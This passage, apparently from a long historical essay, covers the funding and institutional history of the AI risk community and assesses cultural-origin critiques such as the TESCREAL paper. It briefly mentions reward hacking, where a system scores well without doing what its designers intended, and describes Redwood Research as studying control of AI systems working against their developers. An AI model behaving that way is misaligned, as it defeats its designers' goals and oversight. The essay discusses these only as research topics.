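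In 2016 Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, saying it based the decision on the views of three people, including Karnofsky. In 2017 it increased its support, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, mostly for salaries. A review of MIRI's research had strengthened the case that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million. Its total of $15.9 million is nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's.

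Karnofsky had already accepted that the danger from AI was possible when he turned the institute down. His opinion of its people and their research changed later, as did the amount of money he could direct. He argued with the institute in public and gave it money only several years later, which counts against the idea that technology donors simply paid for whatever the institute produced.

### From thousands to billions

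Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than 500 times the Singularity Institute's receipts for all of 2009. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its 2025 giving to all causes, including AI, at more than $1 billion.

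Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide by a platform for public grants, gives estimates for the other funders. The amounts in its table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because the table counts money twice when one funder passes it to another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks more generally.

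Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, are both based in San Francisco and account for about two thirds of the money expected in 2026. Critics are therefore right that Bay Area fortunes pay for most AI safety work today, though this was not true in 2003.

There are also substantial funders elsewhere. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 to AI and other causes. Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches, expected to direct about as much and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main round of 2026, with Tallinn paying $34 million and Moskovitz the rest. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for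 AI, liability laws and off-switches, which a technology investor would be unlikely to support if he were trying to advertise AI.

Very little of the new money pays for restating the core arguments. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, has $68 million over three years. Such grants could influence which problems researchers choose and which results they publish, but they all came decades after Wiener and Good made their arguments.

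MIRI is now a small part of the field it helped to start. In 2024 it took in $1.5 million, spent $6.5 million and had $16.5 million in assets, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

### Thiel leaves

Thiel supported the institute until 2015, and by then it could manage without him. That summer Soares (2015), its new director, reported that 263 donors had given $631,957 in a single fundraising drive to expand the research team. The total was within $200 of the institute's gross receipts for all of 2009.

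Thiel later described the break as a loss of shared purpose. According to the transcript in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he told the Oxford Union that the institute had once wanted faster progress with a little care. When he got back in touch with people by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward, and he felt they had gone from transhumanists to something like Luddites. He saw this confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve AI alignment and should aim to die with more dignity.

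Thiel's memory of the early institute is partly right. Its official mission hadn't changed when he made his first gift, and a donor could easily have read it as a plan to build something. But the worry predated his funding. The larger change came afterwards, when MIRI gave up on building a safe AI itself and eventually called for everyone to stop.

By 2025 Thiel was treating Yudkowsky, whose work he had once funded, as an enemy. In a lecture on 15 September he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, as SpaceDaily reported from recordings. In the next lecture he also called Bostrom a legionnaire of the Antichrist and accused all three of arguing for a world government to stop science, according to Reason (2025). Fortune (2026) observed that this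 kind of language turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one.

Thiel also has a financial interest, as an early investor in AI companies, but he objects mostly to the remedy. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the utopian story about AI was Silicon Valley propaganda, and that a company which promised to be careful and then cut corners was much more plausible. He thought global control of computing power sounded even worse. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he also admitted that the people he disliked were winning the argument. He said that if AI's promoters could offer nothing better than a future in which humans went the way of horses to the glue factory, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too".

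## What did the Singularity Summits and the move to the Bay Area contribute?

Thiel made his first matching offer ten months after the Singularity Institute moved to the Bay Area. In its announcement, which Ruby quotes in *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, the institute said it hoped to "stay in better contact with donors" and to find new staff and collaborators. Three people were now in the area: executive director Tyler Emerson, advocacy director Michael Anissimov, and Yudkowsky, who had arrived in February 2005.

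These reasons concern funding and institutionalization, and they might lead a small charity to move anywhere. The announcement shows no sign of a new interest in risk.

Timelines credits the leadership of Emerson, who had taken over in March 2004, with the move, the first Singularity Summit and Thiel's support. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, an April 2006 post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, also praised Emerson for turning one man's personal venture into a professional advocacy group, and treated Thiel's support as the group's greatest gain. Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because the institute's aims, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed him. The move probably made it easier to meet Thiel, but Yudkowsky had published most of that work before he left Georgia.

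The recruiting plan also predated the move. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. Emerson became executive director a year later. The book presumably became the long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote in California and finished on LessWrong.

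### Seven Summits, one of them at Stanford

The institute's most visible project after the move was the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release for the first one to a transhumanist mailing list. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the summit on 13 May 2006 in the university's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. The co-sponsors were the institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, a student transhumanist association, a design studio, a biotechnology company, and the website of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who gave the keynote. Kurzweil predicted that by the 2040s civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent.

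The release advertised a question for each of nine speakers. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, and the example given was the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. AI was presented as a possible remedy for a danger that came from something else. Drexler's question was also about nanotechnology. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was to compare AI with human skills in light of a recent race between robot cars.

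Only two of the questions were directly about controlling advanced AI. Kurzweil's question included how humans would stay in control, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. A couple of others were closely related. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, was to consider how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse people within a few decades.

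Bostrom may have said more about AI as a threat than the question advertised in the release suggests. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, which lists the talks from all seven years, gives the title of his talk as "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks".

Only the first of the seven Summits was held at Stanford, and two were on the East Coast. The table gives the dates and cities, along with the talks whose titles are most directly about dangerous or safe AI.

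| Date | City | Talks closest to AI risk, by title |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Bostrom on AI and existential risks; Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Yudkowsky on Friendly AI; Omohundro on self-improving AI; J. Storrs Hall on revising Asimov's laws of robotics |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | None |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Yudkowsky on cognitive biases and giant risks; Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion; Ben Goertzel on beneficial general AI |
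| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | David Hanson on characters and friendly AI |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Yudkowsky on open problems in friendly AI |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Muehlhauser on the promise and peril of the Singularity |

That makes eleven out of about 150 talks, panels and introductions. Including titles about how fast AI would take off, or whether wisdom would come with intelligence, might double the figure. The rest of the programme included sessions on a mouse that can regenerate tissue, personal genomics and the decline of violence, and one by the quiz champion Ken Jennings on losing to a computer. In 2008 the talk that came closest to a warning about AI was about robots and unemployment.

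The Summits made the institute better known. By MIRI's account, they regularly drew more than 800 people. An announcement for a talk by institute staff at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, put attendance at about 1,000 and listed coverage in TIME, Wired and The New York Times. It also described the institute as a "networking center" for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, a description that would not have fit the institute in 2001, when it was in Atlanta.

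Some of the speakers were also useful allies. Hofstadter called the Singularity idea wild but thought it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to examine it, and Emerson quoted him in the following year's press release. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke in 2007. The December 2009 edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell was the first to mention Friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky. Norvig could have come across the idea elsewhere, so the Summit may not have led to the mention, but the standard textbook probably introduced more AI students to the worry than any conference did.

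The organisers have given different answers about whose event the Summit was. The Fight Aging! blogger called the institute the "principal driving force" behind the 2006 Summit. Emerson replied that this was only partly accurate, because the institute was co-sponsoring a Stanford event. Yet the press release listed him as its first media contact and gave his telephone number. In August 2007, when Stanford was no longer the host, he said the small number of scientists aware of the issues was "why I have created the summit".

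Later accounts add more founders. MIRI names itself, Kurzweil and Thiel. When Singularity University (2012) announced that it was buying the event, its release credited the institute in one paragraph and Kurzweil and Thiel in another. Kurzweil was chancellor of Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on new technology. All of them probably helped start the event. Stanford's name would have made an odd subject look more respectable in 2006, and the institute had more reason to claim the event once it was a success.

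### DeepMind's first investor

The most important result of the Summits may have been that two of DeepMind's founders met Thiel, who became its first significant investor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London company, now part of Google, in 2010. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which covers Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

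Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a New York Times report, places Hassabis's approach to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house and doesn't mention a Summit. In this account, Hassabis had been preparing for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same number of points. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

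The two versions are compatible if Yudkowsky made the introduction at the Summit and the conversation about chess followed at the party. MIRI's programme confirms that Hassabis and Legg both spoke in San Francisco in August 2010, but the evidence for the introduction is people's memories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis. Hassabis was there, but he is hardly a neutral witness. The Summit very likely led to the investment, although "they met Thiel at the Summit" leaves out the party and the person who made the introduction.

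It also gives Thiel too much credit. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told Ferriss that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, was the real enthusiast. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. He and the other partners thought London was too out of the way, and Hassabis refused to move to California. Nosek promised to fly over for board meetings, and the firm bought about half of Hassabis's company.

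DeepMind's founders knew about the danger before the 2010 Summit. Mallaby traces the company to a 2009 lecture in which Legg said that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and might be impossible to control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and repeated the question. By the summer of 2010, he and Hassabis were looking for money, and Hassabis's talk at the Summit was about a new approach to building general AI.

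So an event run by people who feared badly designed AI probably helped to finance DeepMind, one of the first companies set up to build general AI. This is a better criticism of the institute than the claim that it got its fears from Silicon Valley. DeepMind might have found another investor, but Mallaby says most people thought the plan was nuts, so the search could have taken a while.

### The institute's changing purpose

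The introduction would have looked less odd at the time, because the institute still meant to build its own AI. Its tax filings through 2006, even after it moved to California, kept its original mission of creating a friendly, self-improving AI.

According to Timelines, the first change came in 2007, when the institute adopted a new mission to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to foster a research community. If anything, the institute did more to build AI after the move. In 2008 it made a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project for general AI. Goertzel, the institute's director of research, led its work on the project, and a Google programme funded eleven interns to join him that summer. He stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

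Outsiders found this confusing. In the comments under the Fight Aging! post, Kip Werking complained that the institute's members seemed far too confident that the Singularity would turn out well. Anissimov answered that everyone involved was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking asked why they were then working so hard to bring about the Singularity, and later quoted the institute's stated purpose from its own website, "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson conceded that some of the site's pages were four or five years out of date. He explained that the plan was to find out whether friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if it was.

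Werking still saw a tension, rightly, between the scale of the danger and the institute's hurry. The institute answered that somebody would eventually build a self-improving machine anyway, so a careful group had better get there first. This position was coherent, but a visitor to the website in 2006 could easily have missed it. That makes it easier to understand why Thiel remembered an organisation that wanted faster progress with a little care.

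In 2010 the institute changed its mission to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and added the aim of making humanity more likely to survive future technology. The 2013 version starts with ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". It lists research first among the means, then raising awareness and giving advice, and finally building such an intelligence, but only "as necessary". The official wording made building it a last resort only after the institute had been in the Bay Area for eight years, which is too long for the move itself to be a good explanation.

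The 2013 change followed the sale of the Summit. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced it was taking over the event and the Singularity Institute's name and web domain. Muehlhauser said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and the proceeds would help pay for technical research. He wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) presented the sale as the end of an era. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for twelve years and now had enough supporters to turn to research. This describes the early years poorly. Between 2001 and 2003 the institute was developing a programming language for AI, and the first Summit was still years away. The newsletter also claims that the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving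 AI could destroy humanity, although its founders at first wanted to speed AI up.

Joshua Fox, a commentator who welcomed the sale, thought the Summit had been "always off-topic" for the institute and better suited to its buyer. The list of talks, which included some on mouse regeneration, mostly supports his view. But the Summit indirectly helped to pay for the institute's mathematical work on risk, since most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

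*Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post addressed to a New York Times reporter, points out that Kurzweil's work never caught on in the way that Yudkowsky's did, even though Kurzweil's university bought the Summit brand. If the conference had been the main source of the institute's influence, some of that influence should have passed to the university. The comparison is rough, because Singularity University planned to add subjects such as energy and design and didn't keep the original format. Still, the institute had kept its researchers, its donors and LessWrong, and these seem to have mattered more than the event. There was also some continuity between the Summit and EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the last three Summits, organised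 EA Global in some years.

### Recruits and later organisations

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009. In its review of that year, the institute called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Several of the larger donors discovered the institute through his Harry Potter novel, which he began publishing online in 2010.

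People could use the forum and read the novel without being in California. The four research associates whom the institute announced in December 2012 included a mathematics student at the University of Vienna and Bill Hibbard in Wisconsin. Hibbard was the scientist who had criticised the institute's guidelines in 2003 for ignoring politics, and it is to the institute's credit that it recruited him. It had just given him a $1,000 prize at a conference in Oxford for a paper on preventing unintended behaviour in AI.

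Berkeley, where the institute had its headquarters by then, was a useful place to bring such people together. In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week there working with three others on a problem in the mathematics of friendly AI. One of them was Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. The participants thought they had produced enough for one to three papers.

AI risk institutes were also founded outside the Bay Area. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was older than the first Summit, and Tallinn helped to found two more, at Cambridge in 2012 and in the Boston area in 2014. None of the three was an offshoot of the Singularity Institute, although they had people in common. Tallinn spoke at the 2011 Summit in New York, as did the physicist Max Tegmark, another founder of the Boston-area institute, the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark's talk was titled "The future of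 life: a cosmic perspective". The programme alone can't show whether the Summit had anything to do with their later partnership.

Other organisations moved to California. GiveWell completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, moved there from Britain in 2016 and back in 2019. The Center for Applied Rationality, which had grown out of the Singularity Institute's interest in teaching people to think better, was already there. In 2017 it found that moving to the Bay Area because of its workshops was one of the best predictors of an increase in a participant's expected impact. The participants who moved were probably the most committed to begin with, so this is weak evidence that living there increased their impact.

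By then people in the community were arguing about whether so many of them should live in the Bay Area. Ruby collects some of the complaints. One was that newcomers arrived in Berkeley expecting a community and found a few well-connected people whom everyone was trying to meet. Another came from a member who thought the ideas people discussed in person had "far outstripped" what anyone had posted online. If that was right, living in the Bay Area had become a way to hear the newest arguments, and critics elsewhere couldn't answer arguments that nobody had written down.

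## Which stage do the critiques of cultural origin describe?

Most critics of the AI risk community focus more on its members' beliefs than on where they live. They explain or try to discredit its arguments by pointing to the culture, ideology or interests behind them. These cultural-origin critiques make quite different claims, and it often takes some effort to tell which stage each one describes.

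The critiques also target two different things, the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and the argument that building it would be dangerous. Discrediting the drive to build AGI doesn't weaken the argument that it would be dangerous, and may even strengthen it. If the people building AGI hold a strange ideology, that is one more reason to worry about what they will build.

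### What Gebru and Torres set out to explain

The best-known critique of this kind is Gebru and Torres's paper on the TESCREAL bundle, published in the online journal First Monday in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist whom Google fired after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Torres, a philosopher and historian, spent about ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before turning against it.

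*The TESCREAL Bundle* addresses the question "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?", according to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Jaiswal, 2025). It draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton and the eugenicists who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century, some eugenicists suggested that humans might go beyond perfecting their species and transcend it, an idea that became transhumanism. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call what followed a second wave of eugenics.

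Gebru and Torres place seven movements in this wave, including transhumanism and extropianism, its first organised form. Singularitarianism expects an intelligence explosion, and cosmism adds the colonisation of space. Rationalism, the movement around LessWrong, tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism tries to improve their giving. Longtermism puts great moral weight on the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share roots and members, a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and very rich supporters.

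This account is meant to explain why people want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper with the question "What motivates the drive to attempt to build it?" Torres answered most fully in a podcast discussion published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Torres said the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI companies, but is at most half the reason companies such as DeepMind exist. According to Torres, the founders of such companies had learned about superintelligence from these movements and thought it would decide humanity's future.

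The evidence for DeepMind is good, since Legg was posting to one of Yudkowsky's mailing lists years before he co-founded the company. It is much harder to accept Torres's further claim that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today if the seven movements had never existed, because Turing and Good were discussing machines that could outthink people decades before the late 1980s, when Torres says the bundle began.

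Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI is unsafe. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, such as diagnosing a disease, because they know what it should and shouldn't do, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems of limited scope. Their argument doesn't assume an intelligence explosion or misaligned goals, but they agree with Yudkowsky that companies should stop trying to build AGI. Anyone who cites the paper as a refutation of AI risk has probably misunderstood what it criticizes.

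### Utopia and apocalypse

Gebru and Torres argue that the hope for AGI and the fear of it are "two sides of the same coin". They explain the phrase in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public conversation.

Torres described AI accelerationists and doomers as two schools within one movement. Accelerationists want to build AGI as fast as possible, and doomers expect it to kill everyone. Both imagine people becoming digital, living forever and settling other planets. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity before that happens.

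The hope and the dread about AGI also rest on the same arithmetic. One estimate that longtermists use puts the number of people who could live in the reachable universe at 10<sup>58</sup>. The 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty are a negligible fraction of that number. If AGI determines whether those future people exist, then building it well matters more than anything else, and building it badly would be the worst thing that could happen.

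The vocabulary does too. According to Torres, Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and added utilitarian ones a year later. Under such definitions, a future in which people stayed as they are could count as an existential catastrophe. Torres also warned that longtermists use "humanity" to include whatever descendants people might have, so our own species could disappear without humanity going extinct in their sense. This warning is useful when reading a statement about extinction, because its signatories could mean the loss of our species alone or of its descendants as well.

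People who warn about AGI are often also building it. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and then announced his own AI company. Gebru said he announced it the next day, although Torres has since put the gap at four months. Gebru thought Musk had been consistent, because he predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

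This case explains very well why the community ranks AI above poverty or racial discrimination, but it explains less well why anyone believes AGI would be dangerous. None of the four core arguments involves future people. A machine that turned the Earth into a paperclip factory would kill the eight billion people alive now, which is a catastrophe by anybody's definition of humanity. The enormous number of future people matters only if the chance of disaster is so small that eight billion lives wouldn't justify the effort of preventing it. Gebru once heard the argument in that form, from someone who admitted that the probability might be minute. But many people think the probability is much higher, so they can be alarmed without considering the far future.

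### Brennan's objection

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Outsiders who don't know about these assumptions will find the disagreement baffling.

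Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. Republicans and Democrats agree on very little, but the peasant would notice that they all think citizens should elect their leaders and be free to criticise them. "Liberal democracy" is a good name for what they have in common, but sharing it doesn't make them one party, or make evidence against a Republican policy count against a Democratic one.

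Brennan thinks Torres repeatedly makes a similar mistake by treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the same complaint from people inside and outside the alignment community. Some of them add that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its first advocates believed. The complaint fits Torres's popular writing better than the First Monday paper, because Gebru and Torres acknowledge in the paper that not everyone working towards AGI holds these worldviews. Their argument there depends only on the weaker claim that the ideologies drive the race.

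Brennan also argues that the dispute is really about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of climate change causing human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who cared as much about the far future as longtermists do, but thought climate change was the biggest threat to it, would campaign to ban air travel. Longtermists worry more about AI because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. If they are wrong, an engineer could show it without discussing Galton's ideas about eugenics.

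Brennan is less careful at the end of the essay, reducing the disagreement "entirely and exclusively" to what utopia should look like. This contradicts the essay's earlier diagnosis of a disagreement about facts. The earlier diagnosis seems better, because people with the same utopia in mind, such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen, still disagree completely about whether AGI will get them there.

### Warning about AGI and helping to build it

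Torres made a different charge in 2024, writing in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than the people who fear it.

The evidence is mostly about money and introductions. Tallinn, who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind. In 2021 he put $25 million into Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had just founded, and led its $124 million funding round. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind to build AI, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres thinks Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky but wasn't wrong.

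Torres also cites Thiel's investment in DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit. The broad claim holds up, because people who feared AGI funded some of the first companies that tried to build it and introduced their founders to investors.

In the four-stage scheme, this is the funding and amplification of AGI. The essay contains only one claim about how the risk arguments were formulated, that the doomer narrative "largely emerged" from rationalism and effective altruism. Torres dates both movements to about 2009. All four core arguments had appeared in some form by 2003, so neither movement can have produced them, though both certainly spread them.

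Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. That is a fair reason for governments to take advice from others, but they would still want to know about the danger.

### How the community passes on its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of AI safety in the same 2024 issue of First Monday. Unlike the other critiques, it is openly about how the ideas spread. Ahmed told Hendrix that the study began because she wanted to know what would happen when a small, tightly knit group suddenly became rich. She had often met members of the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it a great deal of money, which was later found to be the proceeds of fraud.

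The team treated AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how its members keep it going through social, intellectual and organisational habits, looking at four places where this happens.

**Online community-building** comes first, through web forums and career advice. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, uses them to choose a career and takes a job building language models. The student keeps reading the forums' safety papers after work and eventually notices that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

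**Forecasting** turns a belief into a number, which is easier to pass on because people can repeat it without knowing how anyone arrived at it. Hendrix mentioned that Senator Chuck Schumer went around the room at a Senate forum on AI asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

Research papers let people work on the community's problems without adopting its philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a good example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about AGI into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer can study reward hacking without having an opinion about extinction. *Mind the Gap!* also traces the AI safety "paradigm" to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which is reasonable for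 the organised field but not for the arguments.

**Prize competitions** pay outsiders to take up the community's questions. The Singularity Institute's prize for Hibbard in 2012 was a small early case.

This is evidence that the arguments were amplified and institutionalized, which is what Ahmed and colleagues say they are describing. They date the community to the early 2000s and don't claim that it originated all of its ideas, so the earlier work of Wiener and Good doesn't contradict their account.

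It is harder to tell whether the community is unusual. The team deliberately left out other groups, so the study can't show whether people in AI ethics recruit students, give out fellowships and look for sympathetic officials in much the same way. Brennan lists fundraising, talking to governments and coaching people for interviews among the activities Torres objects to, and answers that all social movements do these things.

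A better example comes from Ahmed, who told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Some computer science professors took Bankman-Fried's money to get out of a semester's teaching and regarded it as just another grant. Scientists who take money from tobacco companies have to disclose it, and Ahmed thinks a similar rule would make it easier to see whose voices were crowding out others.

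In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) try to test the argument about roots by counting papers. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Following Gebru and Torres, they attribute this neglect to the field's intellectual roots in eugenics.

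Part of that result comes from how the models sorted the papers. They had to put each paper in a single class, and their instructions defined ethics as covering discrimination and safety as covering such things as misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have gone under ethics, whatever its authors called it. Another finding is less affected by this problem. Of the 254 papers identified as focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, so the two fields do seem to be separate. But the papers counted date from 2020 onwards, when the field was already established, and the counts would look the same whether the separation came from eugenics, funding or an ordinary division of labour.

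### Ideas that suit the powerful

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they "align well with Silicon Valley's technological ambition". They don't claim that Silicon Valley invented either one. On this view, technology companies selected these ideas from among many others because they were convenient.

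The critiques cite funding, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also cite political access. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows that a channel of influence existed. To show that anyone used it, a critic would need to know what Katz advised and whether Heinrich changed his mind.

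Their explanation of why the ideas are convenient is weaker. They write that longtermists focus on risks that don't threaten current business models. This may be true of research grants, but it is hardly true of a pause in training, and an international halt would threaten the business of every leading AI company.

Loi and colleagues make stronger arguments when they don't appeal to longtermism's origins. They object that forecasters treat AGI as inevitable when people could decide not to build it. They also object to multiplying personal guesses by astronomical numbers of future people, as if the guesses were measured frequencies like those of a tossed coin. By that calculation, even a 1% chance of affecting nearly infinite generations would outweigh any violation of human rights today. These objections concern the reasoning, so their merit doesn't depend on where longtermism came from.

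Two other writers mainly criticise the people building AGI. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, treats AGI as the centre of a modern faith. A review in Lawfare compares its believers to the alchemists who persuaded a Holy Roman Emperor to pay for the search for the Philosopher's Stone. They expect AGI to let people live forever, raise the dead and remake the universe. These hopes may well explain why some people want AGI so badly, but they don't settle whether AGI would be dangerous.

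Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, goes further and describes an "AI cult". Her main example is SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 with a pitch to investors that depended heavily on the prospect of AGI or superintelligence. Until 2025, she thought such beliefs were too detached from reality to be worth debating, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power". Her evidence on that point is strong, but it concerns amplification and funding: how far the beliefs have spread and how much money now supports them. She says little about the argument that AGI could escape control, and the people she criticises most want to build it quickly.

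### Who gains now?

Some critics write about how AGI is promoted rather than the origin of the idea. *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's critique of the AI industry, describes talk of AGI as a sales technique. The best example is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is reached when AI can produce $100 billion in profits, a definition that doesn't draw on Galton or the Extropians.

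The best-known complaint from the American right is also about present interests, but it targets calls for safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require outside testing of the most advanced AI and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gets the state to write rules in its favour, for instance rules that established companies can afford and new ones can't.

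Anthropic can certainly pay for testing more easily than a start-up can. But Amodei also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, which would hold back the leading companies most, including his own. Working out who would gain from the bill requires reading it. The date of Wiener's article rules out the idea that anyone invented the worry to protect Anthropic, but it doesn't show who would gain.

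When critics treat the plan to build AGI and the argument for slowing it down as one target, their claims can seem to conflict. Loi and colleagues had written that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with political activity by the current US administration, yet Sacks, an adviser to the same president, was attacking proposals based on the risk argument. The two are compatible if the administration likes the plan and dislikes the argument.

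### The claims and their evidence

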